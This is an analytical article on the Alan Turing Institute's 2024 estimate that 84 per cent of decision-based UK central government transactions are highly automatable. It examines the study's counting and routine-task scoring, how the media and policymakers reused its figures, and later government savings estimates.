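# The Alan Turing Institute's estimate of how far AI could automate UK government transactions

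## The study and how it counted government transactions

In March 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, published an estimate of how far AI could automate transactions between central government and the public. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, Straub, Hashem and colleagues estimated that there are about 965 million of these transactions a year. About 143 million of them need a decision from officials, and the researchers rated 84 per cent of those "highly automatable", a term with a technical meaning.

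The eight authors were Vincent Straub, Youmna Hashem, Jonathan Bright, Satyam Bhagwanani, Deborah Morgan, John Francis, Saba Esnaashari and Helen Margetts. All belonged to the Institute's Public Policy Programme, and several also held posts at Oxford or Bath. On 21 March, shortly before the Institute's AI UK event, Horton (2024) reported the findings in *Most government services could be automated with AI*. The paper came out as a preprint, which researchers post without going through a journal, and it seems to have remained one. An online bibliography of the lead author's computer science work up to 2025, *Vincent J. Straub*, lists the 2024 preprint but no journal version.

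Straub and colleagues wanted to fill a gap in research on bureaucracy. Political scientists since Max Weber have studied how officials behave and how policy changes as it passes down to front-line staff. Political economists have measured the size of the state, mostly through budgets and spending. Others have studied what happens when a government digitises one or two particular procedures. According to the paper, nobody had tried to measure the volume and nature of decisions across a whole government, partly because researchers lacked the data and partly because few of them were interested. Without such a measurement, ministers might be enthusiastic about AI without knowing where in government it would save work.

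The Government Digital Service, the unit in charge of moving public services online, had already published a full list of the government's transactional services in July 2012, with the yearly volume of each. No British government had done this before. The unit's dataset *Government Transactional Services*, last updated in April 2018, also gave an average cost per transaction for the busiest services. The 2024 study relied heavily on these older figures. It added an attempt to fill in the services they missed and an analysis of the work behind each decision.

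### Services and transactions

The study defines a service, such as applying for a passport, as an exchange between a government body and a user that the user may have to complete in a particular way to get the result they want. A transaction is a single, digitally recorded exchange of personal information, money, permission, goods or services between the two. One service can involve several transactions.

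Information-based services, such as the government's web guide "COVID-19: guidance and support", let people look something up and involve no decision. The study treats most of them as largely automated already. In decision-based services, such as "Get a passport urgently", the user provides information or money, or asks for permission, and officials have to make a decision, which usually changes a government record. Decision-based services are the ones that take up staff time, so automating them might free some of it.

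The researchers reviewed all 377 services on their list by hand and classed 201 as decision-based. Of the other 176, some only give information, some had too little documentation to classify, and some require a special government account to access. It is quite possible that some services in the last two groups also involve decisions, in which case 201 is too low even for the services on the list.

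### From a list of names to a billion transactions

The government kept no official public register of its services, so the team started from a list that civil servants working on digital services maintain as a community project. The Government Digital Service had recommended the list to them. They copied the names and web addresses, collected the page for each service, and ended up with 377 active services from 57 central government organisations. HM Revenue and Customs and the Department for Education had the most, with 30 each, and the Home Office had 25.

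Finding out how often people used each service was harder. Until 2017 the government ran a website called the Performance Platform, which showed transaction volumes for some central services. The team matched its list against that site, first by name and then, where the names differed, by checking whether a current service was a modified version of an older one. For services still without a number they went to historical figures for 2012 to 2017, which the people behind the Platform had shared with them, and finally to web searches, which produced a handful more. One researcher did the matching and two others checked it. Some of the figures covered only a quarter of a year, and the team multiplied these by four, which the authors acknowledge could mislead for services with busy and quiet seasons. (The government's own transaction data in 2013 used twelve-month totals for exactly that reason.)

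This gave transaction volumes for 118 services and left 259 without a figure. For those 259, the researchers used a multilevel linear regression, a statistical model that predicted a service's transactions from the number of visits to its web page and the type of service. They fitted the model to services with both visit and transaction figures, then applied it to services with only visit figures. A multilevel model allows the formula to differ between groups, which is useful here because many people may read about a benefit without claiming it, while most visitors to a booking page probably book.

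The model had an R² of 0.81, meaning that it accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in volume among the services used to fit it. That is a good fit, but it does not show how well the model predicts volumes for other services, which were not a random sample. They were mostly smaller, and many were too new to appear in the old records. In addition, the web visits are from 2022, while most of the volumes are from 2017 or earlier. The authors call the predictions rough estimates.

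The researchers also suggest, based on their model, that government could use web visits as a proxy for transaction volumes instead of collecting the volumes themselves. This goes a little far, because someone still has to measure real volumes occasionally to fit the model, and the existing data has been ageing since the Performance Platform closed.

The totals below combine the recorded and predicted volumes. The numbers for services without a recorded volume, and for everything that is not decision-based, are calculated by subtraction where the paper does not give them.

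| Group of services | Services | Transactions a year |
|---|---|---|
| All services on the list | 377 | 965 million |
| With a recorded volume | 118 | 866 million |
| With a volume predicted by the model | 259 | 99 million |
| Decision-based | 201 | 143 million |
| All others | 176 | 822 million |

Transactions are very unevenly distributed across services. A single service, "Check if a vehicle is taxed", accounts for more than 600 million transactions, or over 60 per cent of the total. The authors attribute this to factors such as number-plate cameras that look up a vehicle's history automatically and the frequent checks that car insurers have to make. The median service handles around 44,000 transactions a year. The headline figure of "one billion citizen-facing transactions" therefore consists mostly of database lookups, often with no citizen present, plus a few hundred million more familiar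 exchanges.

Straub and colleagues note that their total is close to the 1.03 billion transactions on the Performance Platform in 2017, which used a slightly different definition and included, for instance, passengers arriving at the border. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the recorded volumes came from the Platform or its team's records, which made similar totals likely.

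### How much of the 143 million is measured

The researchers argue that errors in the model would have little effect, because only 99 million of the 965 million transactions come from it. They are right about the grand total, which would change by about 5 per cent even if the model were off by half.

But the grand total is reliable mainly because it includes the vehicle tax check. Without that service, fewer than 365 million transactions remain, and at least 27 per cent of them are modelled. More importantly, the study's main finding is about the 143 million transactions in decision-based services, and the paper does not break that number down into recorded and modelled transactions.

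The published figures imply that at least 84 of the 201 decision-based services, or about two in five, have volumes estimated by the model rather than recorded. The vehicle tax check has four times the volume of the whole decision-based group, so it must lie outside that group. Its volume must also be a recorded one, because it is six times the total the model produced. That leaves at most 117 recorded volumes for the decision-based services.

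The number of transactions those services represent is much less certain. The modelled share of the 143 million could in principle range from almost nothing, if the unmatched decision-based services handle very few transactions, to 69 per cent, if all 99 million modelled transactions belong to decision-based services. As a rough middle case, if decision-based services are as common among the modelled services as on the whole list, and the same average size as the rest, about 53 million of the 143 million, or 37 per cent, would be modelled. In the worst case, where all 99 million belong to decision-based services, a model that was a third too high or too low would shift the 143 million by around 33 million.

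The files released with the study could settle this, because the paper says they give the source of every volume. But *UK Government Public Services Data Catalogue*, by Straub, Francis and colleagues, which six of the study's eight authors maintain, lists no table of volumes by service. It lists the community list of services among its databases and a list of registered government web domains among its datasets. Until the file is found, 143 million is best read as roughly the right size rather than as a count.

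The age of the recorded volumes is a separate problem from the argument about the 99 million. The authors describe the 866 million as coming from services where they had "the true figure available", but most of those figures date from 2017 or earlier, before the pandemic and before the UK left the European Union. The total also combines volumes from several different years as if they came from one. This probably matters little for stable services, but it may matter a good deal for those involving travel, trade or benefits. Without volumes by service, it is hard to say whether the total is too high or too low.

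### What the count leaves out

The researchers call their total an undercount because their list of services is probably incomplete, especially for services with little presence on the web. A later government count found more than 7,100 services. The study also covers only central government, leaving out local councils, the police and the National Health Service, where much of the public's contact with the state takes place.

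The third omission is the transactions that keep a service going after it has started. The study counts about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with disabilities or long-term health conditions, but nothing for the almost 1.4 million existing claims, which also need attention during the year. For benefits in particular, the figures therefore leave out much of the work. That work may also be of a different kind, so one cannot simply scale up the study's results to cover it.

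The authors conclude from this that a full count for the British state would reach "the tens of billions at least", though they say they cannot demonstrate it. They offer no calculation, pointing only to a partial count of central government that already comes to nearly a billion. The extrapolation is shaky because a single automated lookup accounts for so much of that billion. The case for an undercount of decisions is much stronger, because each of the three omissions clearly leaves some decisions out.

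### Services that come and go

The team could find transaction volumes for fewer than a third of its services, and it attributes this mainly to turnover. Many of the services had not existed a few years earlier. Covid-19 and Brexit led to some new ones, while others had changed, as welfare services did when Universal Credit merged several older benefits into one.

The low match rate is slightly ambiguous evidence of turnover, because the Performance Platform never covered every service and matching by name will miss some that were only renamed. The study's historical data are more persuasive. The researchers gathered volumes for 457 retired services, more than the number of active services on their list.

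Turnover makes automation a riskier investment. If a department builds a system around one application form, the form may disappear or the rules behind it may change before the system has paid for itself. Straub and colleagues therefore recommend that government automate general procedures rather than individual services. For example, software that checks a supporting document could outlast any particular licence or grant that requires one. This advice is sensible if different services share the same steps, and the researchers had to break each service into steps to find out whether they do.

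## How the study scored services and reached 84 per cent

The researchers broke services into tasks using a method that labour economists use to estimate which jobs computers could take over. The method classifies each task as routine or non-routine, and a service's score is the share of its tasks that are routine. Of the 143 million transactions, 84 per cent belong to services that score at least three quarters.

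### The idea that computers do routine work

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, wanted to explain why American employers who adopted computers also came to rely more on college-educated workers. Computers follow stored instructions quickly and accurately, so they defined a task as routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Much of a bookkeeper's calculating was routine, but driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were not, because nobody understood well enough how people do these things to write down the rules.

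Their model predicted that as computers became cheaper, employers would use them in place of people for routine tasks and would want more people for non-routine work. American data for 1960 to 1998 fit the prediction. From the 1970s, workers did less routine work and more analysis and communication, and the change was largest in the industries that computerised fastest. The link between routine work and computerisation is therefore well supported, at least for the computers of the last century. But the evidence covers a whole economy, so a manager cannot use it to decide whether a particular procedure is worth automating.

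Other economists later turned the idea into a score for each occupation. The Turing study largely follows the procedure in Mihaylov and Tijdens's *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content* (2019), which sorted 3,264 task descriptions into five categories. The descriptions came from the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), a catalogue of jobs that many countries use for their statistics.

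| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Keeping records, checking documents for accuracy, approving or rejecting loan applications |
| Routine manual | Sorting mail, operating factory machines |
| Non-routine analytic | Evaluating, planning, interpreting data |
| Non-routine interactive | Advising, negotiating, interviewing |
| Non-routine manual | Driving, cleaning, repairing buildings |

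Mihaylov and Tijdens classed a task as routine if they judged that any computer technology then available could replace the person doing it. Routine tasks are therefore automatable partly by definition. They acknowledge that the judgements are subjective.

### From web pages to tasks

Straub and colleagues made one large change to the method by scoring services instead of occupations. An official may work on several services and have other duties. The researchers treated each service as a bundle of tasks, so they could ask how much of "Get a passport urgently" a computer might do without assuming that anyone's whole job would be automated. They state that they do not think AI can directly replace the staff involved.

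For each of the 201 decision-based services, at least one author read the web page and the guidance, then followed the steps an applicant has to take. They used those steps to work out what officials would have to do, and chose matching tasks from a list of 193 in the ISCO catalogue. The team did this as desk research, without help from the departments that run the services.

The average service received 7.1 tasks. (The paper gives a maximum of 230, which must be a misprint, because the list has only 193 tasks and a single service with 230 would produce a far wider spread than the one reported.) Four tasks came up in more than 100 services each:

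- recording, preparing, sorting, classifying and filing information
- verifying the accuracy of the information provided
- filing and storing completed documents on a computer
- maintaining a computer filing system to store, retrieve or update documents

All four fit the routine cognitive category. Three of them involve filing, and the last two seem to describe much the same activity. That overlap can affect the result, because the score depends on the number of tasks. A service with these four tasks and one difficult judgement about eligibility would be 80 per cent routine, enough to be labelled "highly automatable". If the coder had merged the three filing tasks into one, the same service would be 67 per cent routine and would not get the label.

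The applicant's steps are also an imperfect guide to the officials' work. An applicant sees the form and the request for documents, but not the fraud check, the query to another department or the discussion between two officials about an unusual case. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot be sure they matched tasks to services correctly, and that the ISCO catalogue is international and was not designed for the British public sector. They recommend a more detailed exercise with the staff who do the work.

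Services with fewer tasks tended to score higher, which the authors find unsurprising. This may partly reflect how much detail each web page gives. If a page gives little detail about how officials reach a decision, the coder will probably list only a few generic clerical steps, all of them routine. The paper reports no comparison with a second, independent coder, which would have helped to show how much the lists depend on the person making them.

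### The AST index

The researchers call their score the Automatability of Service Tasks (AST) index. It follows the formula that Mihaylov and Tijdens used for occupations:

AST = (routine cognitive + routine manual) − (non-routine analytic + non-routine interactive + non-routine manual)

Each term is a share of the service's tasks, so the result ranges from −1, where every task is non-routine, to 1, where every task is routine. To make it easier to read, the researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, which is the same as adding 1 and dividing by 2.

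If a service has six routine tasks and two non-routine ones, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the difference between them is 0.5. Adding 1 and halving gives 0.75, which is exactly the study's threshold for a highly automatable service. The rescaled score always equals the share of routine tasks, because the rescaling reverses the subtraction. The five categories affect the score only by whether they are routine or non-routine, so a coder who confuses two kinds of routine work does no harm to it.

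Straub and colleagues took the threshold of 0.75 from earlier research and describe it as typical of labour economics. It is slightly stricter than the 70 per cent that Mihaylov and Tijdens apply to shares of routine tasks and attribute to most previous studies. In the best-known of those studies, however, Frey and Osborne used 70 per cent for the estimated probability that computers could take over an occupation. Neither Mihaylov and Tijdens nor Straub and colleagues checked their threshold against cases in which someone had actually automated the work.

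Mihaylov and Tijdens warn that a high share of routine tasks does not guarantee automation. They found 27 occupations made up entirely of routine tasks, and these still employed about 400,000 people in the Netherlands in 2017.

### What the scores looked like

The table gives the scores of the 201 decision-based services. The two middle rows come from subtracting the paper's cumulative figures.

| AST index | Services | Share of services |
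|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 to just below 0.75 | 51 | 25% |
| 0.75 to just below 1 | 83 | 41% |
| Exactly 1 | 66 | 33% |

149 services, or 74 per cent, reached the threshold. By comparison, only about 16 per cent of the occupations that Mihaylov and Tijdens scored were at least 70 per cent routine. The gap is believable because the Turing team's task lists consist largely of clerical work, and the clerical workers in Mihaylov and Tijdens's study also did mostly routine cognitive tasks.

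The study selected services in which officials have to make a decision, yet a third of them (66) scored 1, meaning that they contain no non-routine task. Either the coders counted the decision as routine, or it does not appear on the list of tasks. The first explanation is quite possible, since Mihaylov and Tijdens classify approving or rejecting a loan as routine, and many official decisions consist of checking an applicant against fixed criteria. Without the task list for each service, one cannot tell how often the decision was left out.

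All 20 services of the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency passed the threshold. The highest-scoring topics were driving and transport, and education, training and skills. Benefits, childcare and parenting, and national security scored lowest. One of the least automatable services was "Appeal against a visa or immigration decision", where most people would expect a person to hear the case. This ordering makes sense and suggests that the index picks up real differences between services, even if individual scores are rough.

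The share of transactions is higher than the share of services because the highly automatable services are busier. They handle an average of about 800,000 transactions a year each, compared with about 440,000 for the rest. The highly automatable services account for 84 per cent of all transactions, or 120 million.

The paper also reports that 70 services scored between 0.9 and 1 and handle roughly 90 million transactions, or 69 per cent of the volume. These two figures do not match, because 90 million is 63 per cent of 143 million, and 69 per cent would be about 99 million. On either figure, most decision-based transactions belong to services that the coders found almost entirely routine.

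This makes the 84 per cent less sensitive to coding errors than the 74 per cent. A service with seven tasks, about the average, passes the threshold if one task is non-routine and fails if two are. Straub and colleagues' chart of scores suggests that about 40 of the 149 scored between 0.75 and 0.8. If the coders had labelled one more task non-routine in each, nearly all would have failed, and the proportion of highly automatable services would have fallen to about 54 per cent. The proportion of transactions could not have fallen below the 63 or 69 per cent in the top band. An error that affected many services at once, such as counting filing several times, could have a larger effect.

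### From routine tasks to automation by AI

The 84 per cent figure counts every transaction of a service that reaches the threshold, even if a quarter of the service's tasks are non-routine. It counts none from services just below the threshold, although most of their tasks are routine. The figure is therefore not the share of government work that AI could do, even if every task is correctly labelled. Computer Weekly's *Turing Institute* went well beyond what the index measures when it reported that 84 per cent of the transactions "could be easily automated".

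The study's most serious gap is that it does not measure how much of the work is already automated. The paper mentions this in a brief parenthesis, but it directly affects the size of the opportunity. Every service in the study has an online presence, and an online form can store an application without an official filing anything. Officials may therefore no longer do some of the most common tasks on the coders' lists. Software has been able to handle routine tasks for decades, so the services with the highest scores are probably also the ones departments have automated the most.

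A second assumption is that every task takes the same amount of time. Suppose that in the eight-task service above, each routine task takes two minutes and each non-routine task takes twenty. The service still scores 0.75, but the routine tasks take up only 12 of the 52 minutes, or 23 per cent. The authors gave all tasks equal weight because they had no clear data on time use, and they say this could make their estimate too high or too low. An overestimate seems more likely for services in which officials spend most of their time on a few hard judgements. Time data can be collected. *Working time in the public sector* (Nguyen, 2025) describes an official pilot survey in which public employees recorded their activities in an online diary.

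The index also has little to do with AI. The routine-task model dates from a time when software needed explicit instructions, and Autor and colleagues noted that programs which learn to recognise patterns had so far played little part in computerisation. If a task follows explicit rules, ordinary software can do it, so a high score may identify a service that needs a better database or a redesigned form rather than AI. AI systems can now drive through city traffic and read handwriting, which were Autor and colleagues' two examples of non-routine tasks in 2003, so a low score is not good evidence that AI cannot help.

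Straub and colleagues agree that the old boundary is moving. In a separate exercise, they examined what generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or code) might do for services that scored badly on the index.

### Generative AI and the low-scoring services

The researchers devised a rubric called Potential for Generative AI, or PGenAI. It grades a service as having no, low, medium or high potential, based on whether generative AI could support officials with work such as managing cases, answering requests from the public and maintaining records. The graders considered the tasks in each service, how officials organise the work and the physical objects they use. They did not test any AI system on the services.

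The team graded 20 of the 52 services that fell below the threshold, which it describes as high-volume services and government priorities. It rated 14 as having medium potential, including applications for legal aid, pension credit and student visas. It rated five as low, including national security vetting and help with funeral costs. The only one with high potential was the register of landlords' exemptions from minimum energy efficiency standards. None of the 20 received the grade "no potential".

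Some of the grades are hard to explain. A skilled worker visa has medium potential but a standard visitor visa has low. Disability living allowance and attendance allowance, which both help with the extra costs of a disability, are also in different groups. The way officials handle the cases may justify these differences, but the body of the paper does not explain how.

The researchers conclude that generative AI offers "even higher potential for automation" than the share of routine tasks would suggest, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The rubric deliberately does not distinguish AI that does a task from AI that helps an official do it, so a medium grade could mean that an official drafts letters faster but still decides every case. The sample is also small and covers only services that the team considered important. The exercise gives a reason to look beyond routine tasks,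 but the 84 per cent comes entirely from the AST index.

### The one-minute saving

The study's best-known estimate of the benefit is that saving a minute per transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work a year. The arithmetic is simple:

- 84 per cent of 143 million transactions is about 120 million.
- One minute for each of them is 120 million minutes, or 2 million hours.
- A full-time employee works 36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks, or about 1,693 hours a year.
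- Two million hours divided by 1,693 is about 1,180 person-years, which the paper rounds to 1,200.

The abstract describes this as saving a minute on each "complex transaction", which would normally mean all 143 million and give about 1,400 person-years. The body of the paper applies the minute only to the highly automatable transactions, which gives the figure of 1,200.

The saving is small compared with the size of the civil service. The paper puts the workforce at about 500,000, so 1,180 person-years is roughly 0.24 per cent of the total, or about 0.4 per cent of the slightly more than half who work in service delivery. The paper calls the opportunity "huge", but that description depends on the number of transactions and the hope of saving much more than a minute on each.

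The researchers chose the saving of one minute per transaction as an illustration, and nobody measured it. Their wording, "even one minute", suggests that they thought it cautious. The result is directly proportional to this figure, so ten seconds per transaction would free about 200 person-years and five minutes about 5,900. The average also has to include transactions that already take no staff time and so offer no saving. A minute would be a modest target if officials typically spent half an hour on each case, but unrealistic if most of the 120 million transactions already went through without staff involvement.

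## How the estimate was received and used in arguments about the state

News outlets reported the study within a day of its announcement and mostly repeated the 84 per cent figure. Over the next year and a half, a think tank and the head of the Turing's policy programme used the study's figures to argue for changes in how government works. The meaning of the figures changed several times during this period.

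### From "highly automatable" to "easily automated"

The Alan Turing Institute announced the findings on 20 March 2024 under a headline that AI "could help automate" around 84 per cent of repetitive transactions. The next day Horton reported that the researchers believed 84 per cent of the transactions "could be easily automated". UKAuthority, a news site about public sector technology, printed almost the same sentence, so the phrase probably came from the institute's press material. The paper's own label, "highly automatable", does not describe how hard the automation would be. Both articles also quote Jonathan Bright, one of the study's authors, saying that accurate automation "will require a lot of work".

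Other outlets applied the percentage for transactions to services. PublicTechnology's *More than four in five government transactions ripe for automation* reported that 84 per cent of the services could be easily automated, but the study's figure for services was 74 per cent. It also reported that 69 per cent of services consisted almost entirely of routine tasks, but the study put 70 of the 201 services (35 per cent) in that band. Two weeks later, Global Government Forum's news round-up *AI could automate 84% of repetitive service transactions across government* (2024) also applied the 84 per cent to services.

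The largest error was in the headline of NDTV's *From Passport Processing To Registering To Vote* (2024), which said that AI could take over "84% Government Jobs". The article itself discusses services, and the study made no estimate of jobs.

The coverage also understated the possible saving. Bright told reporters that saving a minute per transaction would free up "hundreds of thousands of hours" a year, but the paper's figure is about 2 million hours. None of these articles gives that figure, so readers were told that automation would be easier than the study had shown and would save less than half the time calculated in the study.

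Later in 2024 FutureScot, a Scottish technology magazine, said the study was meant to supply missing evidence on how well AI works in public services. This is a more basic misreading, because the researchers did not observe any AI system at work.

PublicTechnology made mistakes with the percentages but was the most careful about the study's limits, listing four of those acknowledged in the paper. None of the coverage quotes an outside researcher on whether the counting and scoring were sound. The people journalists asked for a response talked about the consequences for staff instead.

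### What would happen to the time saved

The study appeared while ministers were openly discussing a smaller civil service. A month earlier, PublicTechnology noted, the Cabinet Office minister Oliver Dowden had called AI the "only sustainable path" to reducing its size. The only official reaction in the coverage came from a government spokesperson, who welcomed the study but took a softer line, saying that the government had never seen AI as a tool "to simply replace jobs" and wanted to free staff from administration. The spokesperson made no new commitments. The one target mentioned, bringing at least 50 of the 75 most important digital services up to a "Great" standard, already existed.

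Jon Richards, assistant general secretary of the public service union Unison, conditionally welcomed the idea in Computer Weekly. He said public services were short of money and staff, and that AI might free people from repetitive work to spend more time with the public. But he warned ministers and employers against using it "just to save money by making yet more cuts and redundancies", and wanted unions involved in the decisions.

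Dan Lucy of the Institute for Employment Studies, a research organisation, told the same magazine that AI typically affects tasks rather than whole jobs. His example was National Grid, which now inspects power lines with drones instead of people and so needs staff who can operate drones. He thought the benefits would depend on employers having a plan for their workforce.

Lucy's distinction fits the study, since the researchers did not expect AI to replace staff directly either, but it does not answer Richards's worry. If software takes over a fifth of the work in an office of fifty people, no single job has been automated, yet the employer could manage with about forty. The employer would decide on budget grounds whether to cut the ten posts or give everyone more time for difficult cases, and the study offers no evidence on what departments would choose.

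Bright raised a third possibility in his interview with FutureScot, saying that one of his "biggest fears" was that government would squander the savings by asking for more work. If AI lets an official write a 1,000-word report quickly, a manager may start to want 5,000 words. He said public sector productivity, though hard to measure, had barely risen in 20 years despite a great deal of new digital technology. His concern seriously qualifies the study he co-wrote, because its estimate of 1,200 person-years is based on the amount of work staying the same.

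### A think tank's use of the billion

In November 2024 the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, published *In the blink of an AI* (Robinson and Salutin, 2024), a report on backlogs in public services. The report opens with the estimate that the UK conducts about one billion citizen-facing transactions a year across around 400 services, in nearly the same words as the Turing abstract. The software company ServiceNow sponsored the report, and the foundation states that it kept full editorial independence.

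Robinson and Salutin use the figure of a billion transactions only to convey the size of the state. They estimated savings by taking results from places that had already introduced chatbots, automated phone lines and similar tools, and applying them to British waiting times. In 2022–23, they calculated, people spent the equivalent of 6,895 working years on the phone to the Department for Work and Pensions and HM Revenue and Customs. They judged that two thirds of the calls could be automated, and put the total saving at 8.12 million hours, or more than 4,300 working years.

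That is four times the Turing study's 2 million hours, but the Turing figure measures officials' time. The 8.12 million hours seem to be mostly callers' time, as they equal a little under two thirds of the years spent on the phone. Shorter calls would benefit the public, but cutting an hour of a caller's time on hold does not free an hour of staff time.

Robinson and Salutin used their figures to argue that government is too cautious. They proposed a "parity of risk principle", under which departments would have to consider the risks of not automating a process as well as the risks of automating it. The rule is reasonable where a backlog is already harming people, but applying it would require better evidence on error rates than either estimate provides.

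### A billion "micro-transactions"

The most prominent restatement came from Cosmina Dorobantu, who directed the Turing's Public Policy Programme jointly with Helen Margetts, who co-wrote the study. On 20 January 2025, Dorobantu gave evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, an informal group of MPs and peers. According to the transcript in APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025), she advised officials to think of any administrative process as "a string of micro-transactions". In a passport application, these would include validating the photo or cross-checking the text. She said that a study by the programme had found about one billion of these micro-transactions a year in central government, 120 million of them with very high potential for automation.

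In August 2025, when Labour was by then in government, LabourList, a news site about the party, published a sponsored article, *From passports to policymaking*, that repeated the claim and most of the surrounding text. The article gives the same two figures and adds triaging documents to the examples.

Both numbers come from the 2024 study, which counted whole exchanges between a user and a government body, not micro-transactions.

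| Unit | Example | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Urgent passports | 377 services, 201 of them decision-based |
| Transaction | One person's application for an urgent passport | 965 million a year, 143 million of them in decision-based services |
| Task | Verifying the information in that application | An average of 7.1 per decision-based service, with no yearly total |

A photo check is a task in this scheme, and the study has no figure for how many tasks officials complete in a year. A rough guess is about a billion, assuming that the 143 million decision-based transactions involve an average of 7.1 tasks each, as the average service does. This matches Dorobantu's total only by coincidence, because most of that total consists of automated vehicle tax checks.

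By the same guess, 120 million is probably much too low as a count of small steps. The 120 million transactions belong to services in which at least three quarters of the tasks are routine, so they would contain roughly 640 million routine tasks. The true number may well be lower, because the services with the highest scores tend to have fewer tasks and software already does some of the work, but it is still likely to be several times 120 million.

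The change of unit also affects how much time one can expect to save. Saving a minute may be a modest goal for an entire passport application, but a photo check may take less than a minute in total.

The new comparison is also misleading. Saying that 120 million out of a billion transactions have very high potential may suggest that AI can do little for the other 88 per cent, when most of those are lookups that already run without an official. The study's 84 per cent is the same 120 million divided by the 143 million transactions that need a decision.

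### The case for automating small steps

Dorobantu's advice does not depend on these numbers. She told the parliamentary group that large parts of the public sector dream of automating entire processes, and that such projects tend to be poorly designed and deployed and to provoke public backlash. She gave the group no examples, but her observation carries some weight because her programme had advised more than 100 public bodies.

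Departments have good practical reasons to automate single steps first. A department can test a photo checker against photos that officials have already accepted or rejected, which is much easier than testing whether a system decides whole applications fairly. If the checker fails, an official can take over that step while the rest of the process continues. This approach also fits the 2024 study's advice to automate general procedures.

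The approach also makes the study's threshold unnecessary. A department that automates single steps does not have to decide whether a whole service is "highly automatable", so it can also automate steps in services that scored below the threshold.

The main objection is that a department may speed up steps it should have abolished. At the same meeting, Morgan Rees of the consultancy Capgemini argued that government should use AI to do things differently, not just faster. For instance, if one department already holds a verified photo of the applicant, sharing it might save more than checking a new one by machine. Automating small steps also saves little, and even that can be lost if an official has to reopen the case to check the result. On balance, the advice seems right for decisions that affect people's rights, provided someone first asks whether the step is necessary.

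Dorobantu expected motivation to be the difficulty, since automating minutiae "won't make front-page news". The group's own action points support her view. They recommend automating "administrative tasks such as passport applications and benefit eligibility checks", which are the whole processes she had advised officials to break up.

The LabourList article says that AI will improve services only if the public uses them, a condition the study does not address. People with low incomes or few digital skills see fewer benefits in AI and have more concerns about it. A department could therefore automate a step and still save little if many applicants keep phoning or writing instead.

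### What became of the programme

The Public Policy Programme lost both its directors in the same year. In July 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's board proposing a shift to national security, defence and "sovereign capability", meaning technology the UK controls. The minister Lord Vallance described the letter in a written answer, reproduced on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (*Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The institute agreed to step up this work and told The Stack, a technology news site, that it would close, complete or spin out a significant number of projects outside its new focus.

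On 3 September a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's assessment of the programme's potential closure, given that both co-directors had recently left. In his reply, also on Parallel Parliament, Vallance said that the institute was independent and was handling its consultations internally, but he gave no assessment.

Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) gives a possible reason for the programme's decline. At a staff meeting that month, the institute's leaders allegedly said that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. If the account is accurate, the leaders' position is strange, because the institute's main funder was counting on AI to improve public services.

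In October the institute launched a new research programme in three areas: defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health (Horton, 2025, *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*). In 2026 the institute's website listed these areas and fundamental research, but not public policy. The old public policy programme's pages were still online, and the newest item on its impact page dated from February 2025. The programme was no longer one of the institute's main areas of research, whether or not it had been formally closed.

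Much of the programme's leadership has moved to the London School of Economics. Dorobantu joined the school's Data Science Institute in 2025. LSE (2026) announced in March 2026 that it had hired two more Turing researchers, including Florian Ostmann, the programme's former director of AI governance. In June LSE appointed Margetts to lead the Data Science Institute, with Dorobantu as co-director, and to turn it into a new institute for technology and society.

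The Turing has continued in the direction that Kyle set. A 2026 review by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding body, found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged that value for money was "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports that the panel wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had since found "positive progress". A mission centred on defence still leaves little room for research on passports and benefits, so the more detailed study that Straub and colleagues recommended, carried out with the staff who run the services, will probably have to come from government departments or another research group.

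## What job analyses, surveys and trials show about the savings

Since the Turing study came out, government departments have published much larger estimates, from £6.3 billion a year for the civil service to more than £45 billion for the whole public sector. The study's 1,200 person-years would be worth about £40 million at the value that government analysts place on civil servants' time. The larger estimates are based on judgements about what AI could do in each job, while trials and departmental accounts suggest smaller savings.

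### The £45 billion estimate

The largest figure comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that fully digitising public services could bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4 to 7 per cent of public spending. DSIT's written answer to Parliament, *Electronic Government* (2025), splits this into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.

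The £36 billion savings estimate began as a job analysis. In *Artificial Intelligence*, another written answer, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said that analysts studied 350,000 public sector roles using civil service data, then scaled the productivity savings up to the wider public sector. The scaling is the weakest step because most public employees work outside the civil service, and a nurse or a teacher spends the day very differently from an official who processes forms.

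Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes a note about the method, which another minister sent to MPs. The note gave £36 billion as a conservative figure and £72 billion as an upper bound. This probably explains the range of 4 to 7 per cent. If £45 billion is 4 per cent of spending, 7 per cent is about £79 billion, close to the £82 billion that the three parts would total with the upper bound. The note set no date for the savings and said departments still had to work out what the projects would cost.

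In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Laura Gilbert, who had set up the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, called the estimate's method "perfectly good" and the result "a reasonable guess, but of course it is a guess". She expected some easy gains at first, followed by many projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1 per cent. She would have preferred a list of 15 to 25 specific projects that evaluated what each would achieve.

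Richard Pope, the first product manager of the GOV.UK website, told the same hearing that AI had become "synonymous with savings", even though better design and ordinary software could also save money. He said a new planning system had saved council officials a lot of time and, as far as he knew, contained no AI. Narayan attributed the whole £36 billion to using AI, although the government's earlier review had also listed process simplification and cheaper online channels.

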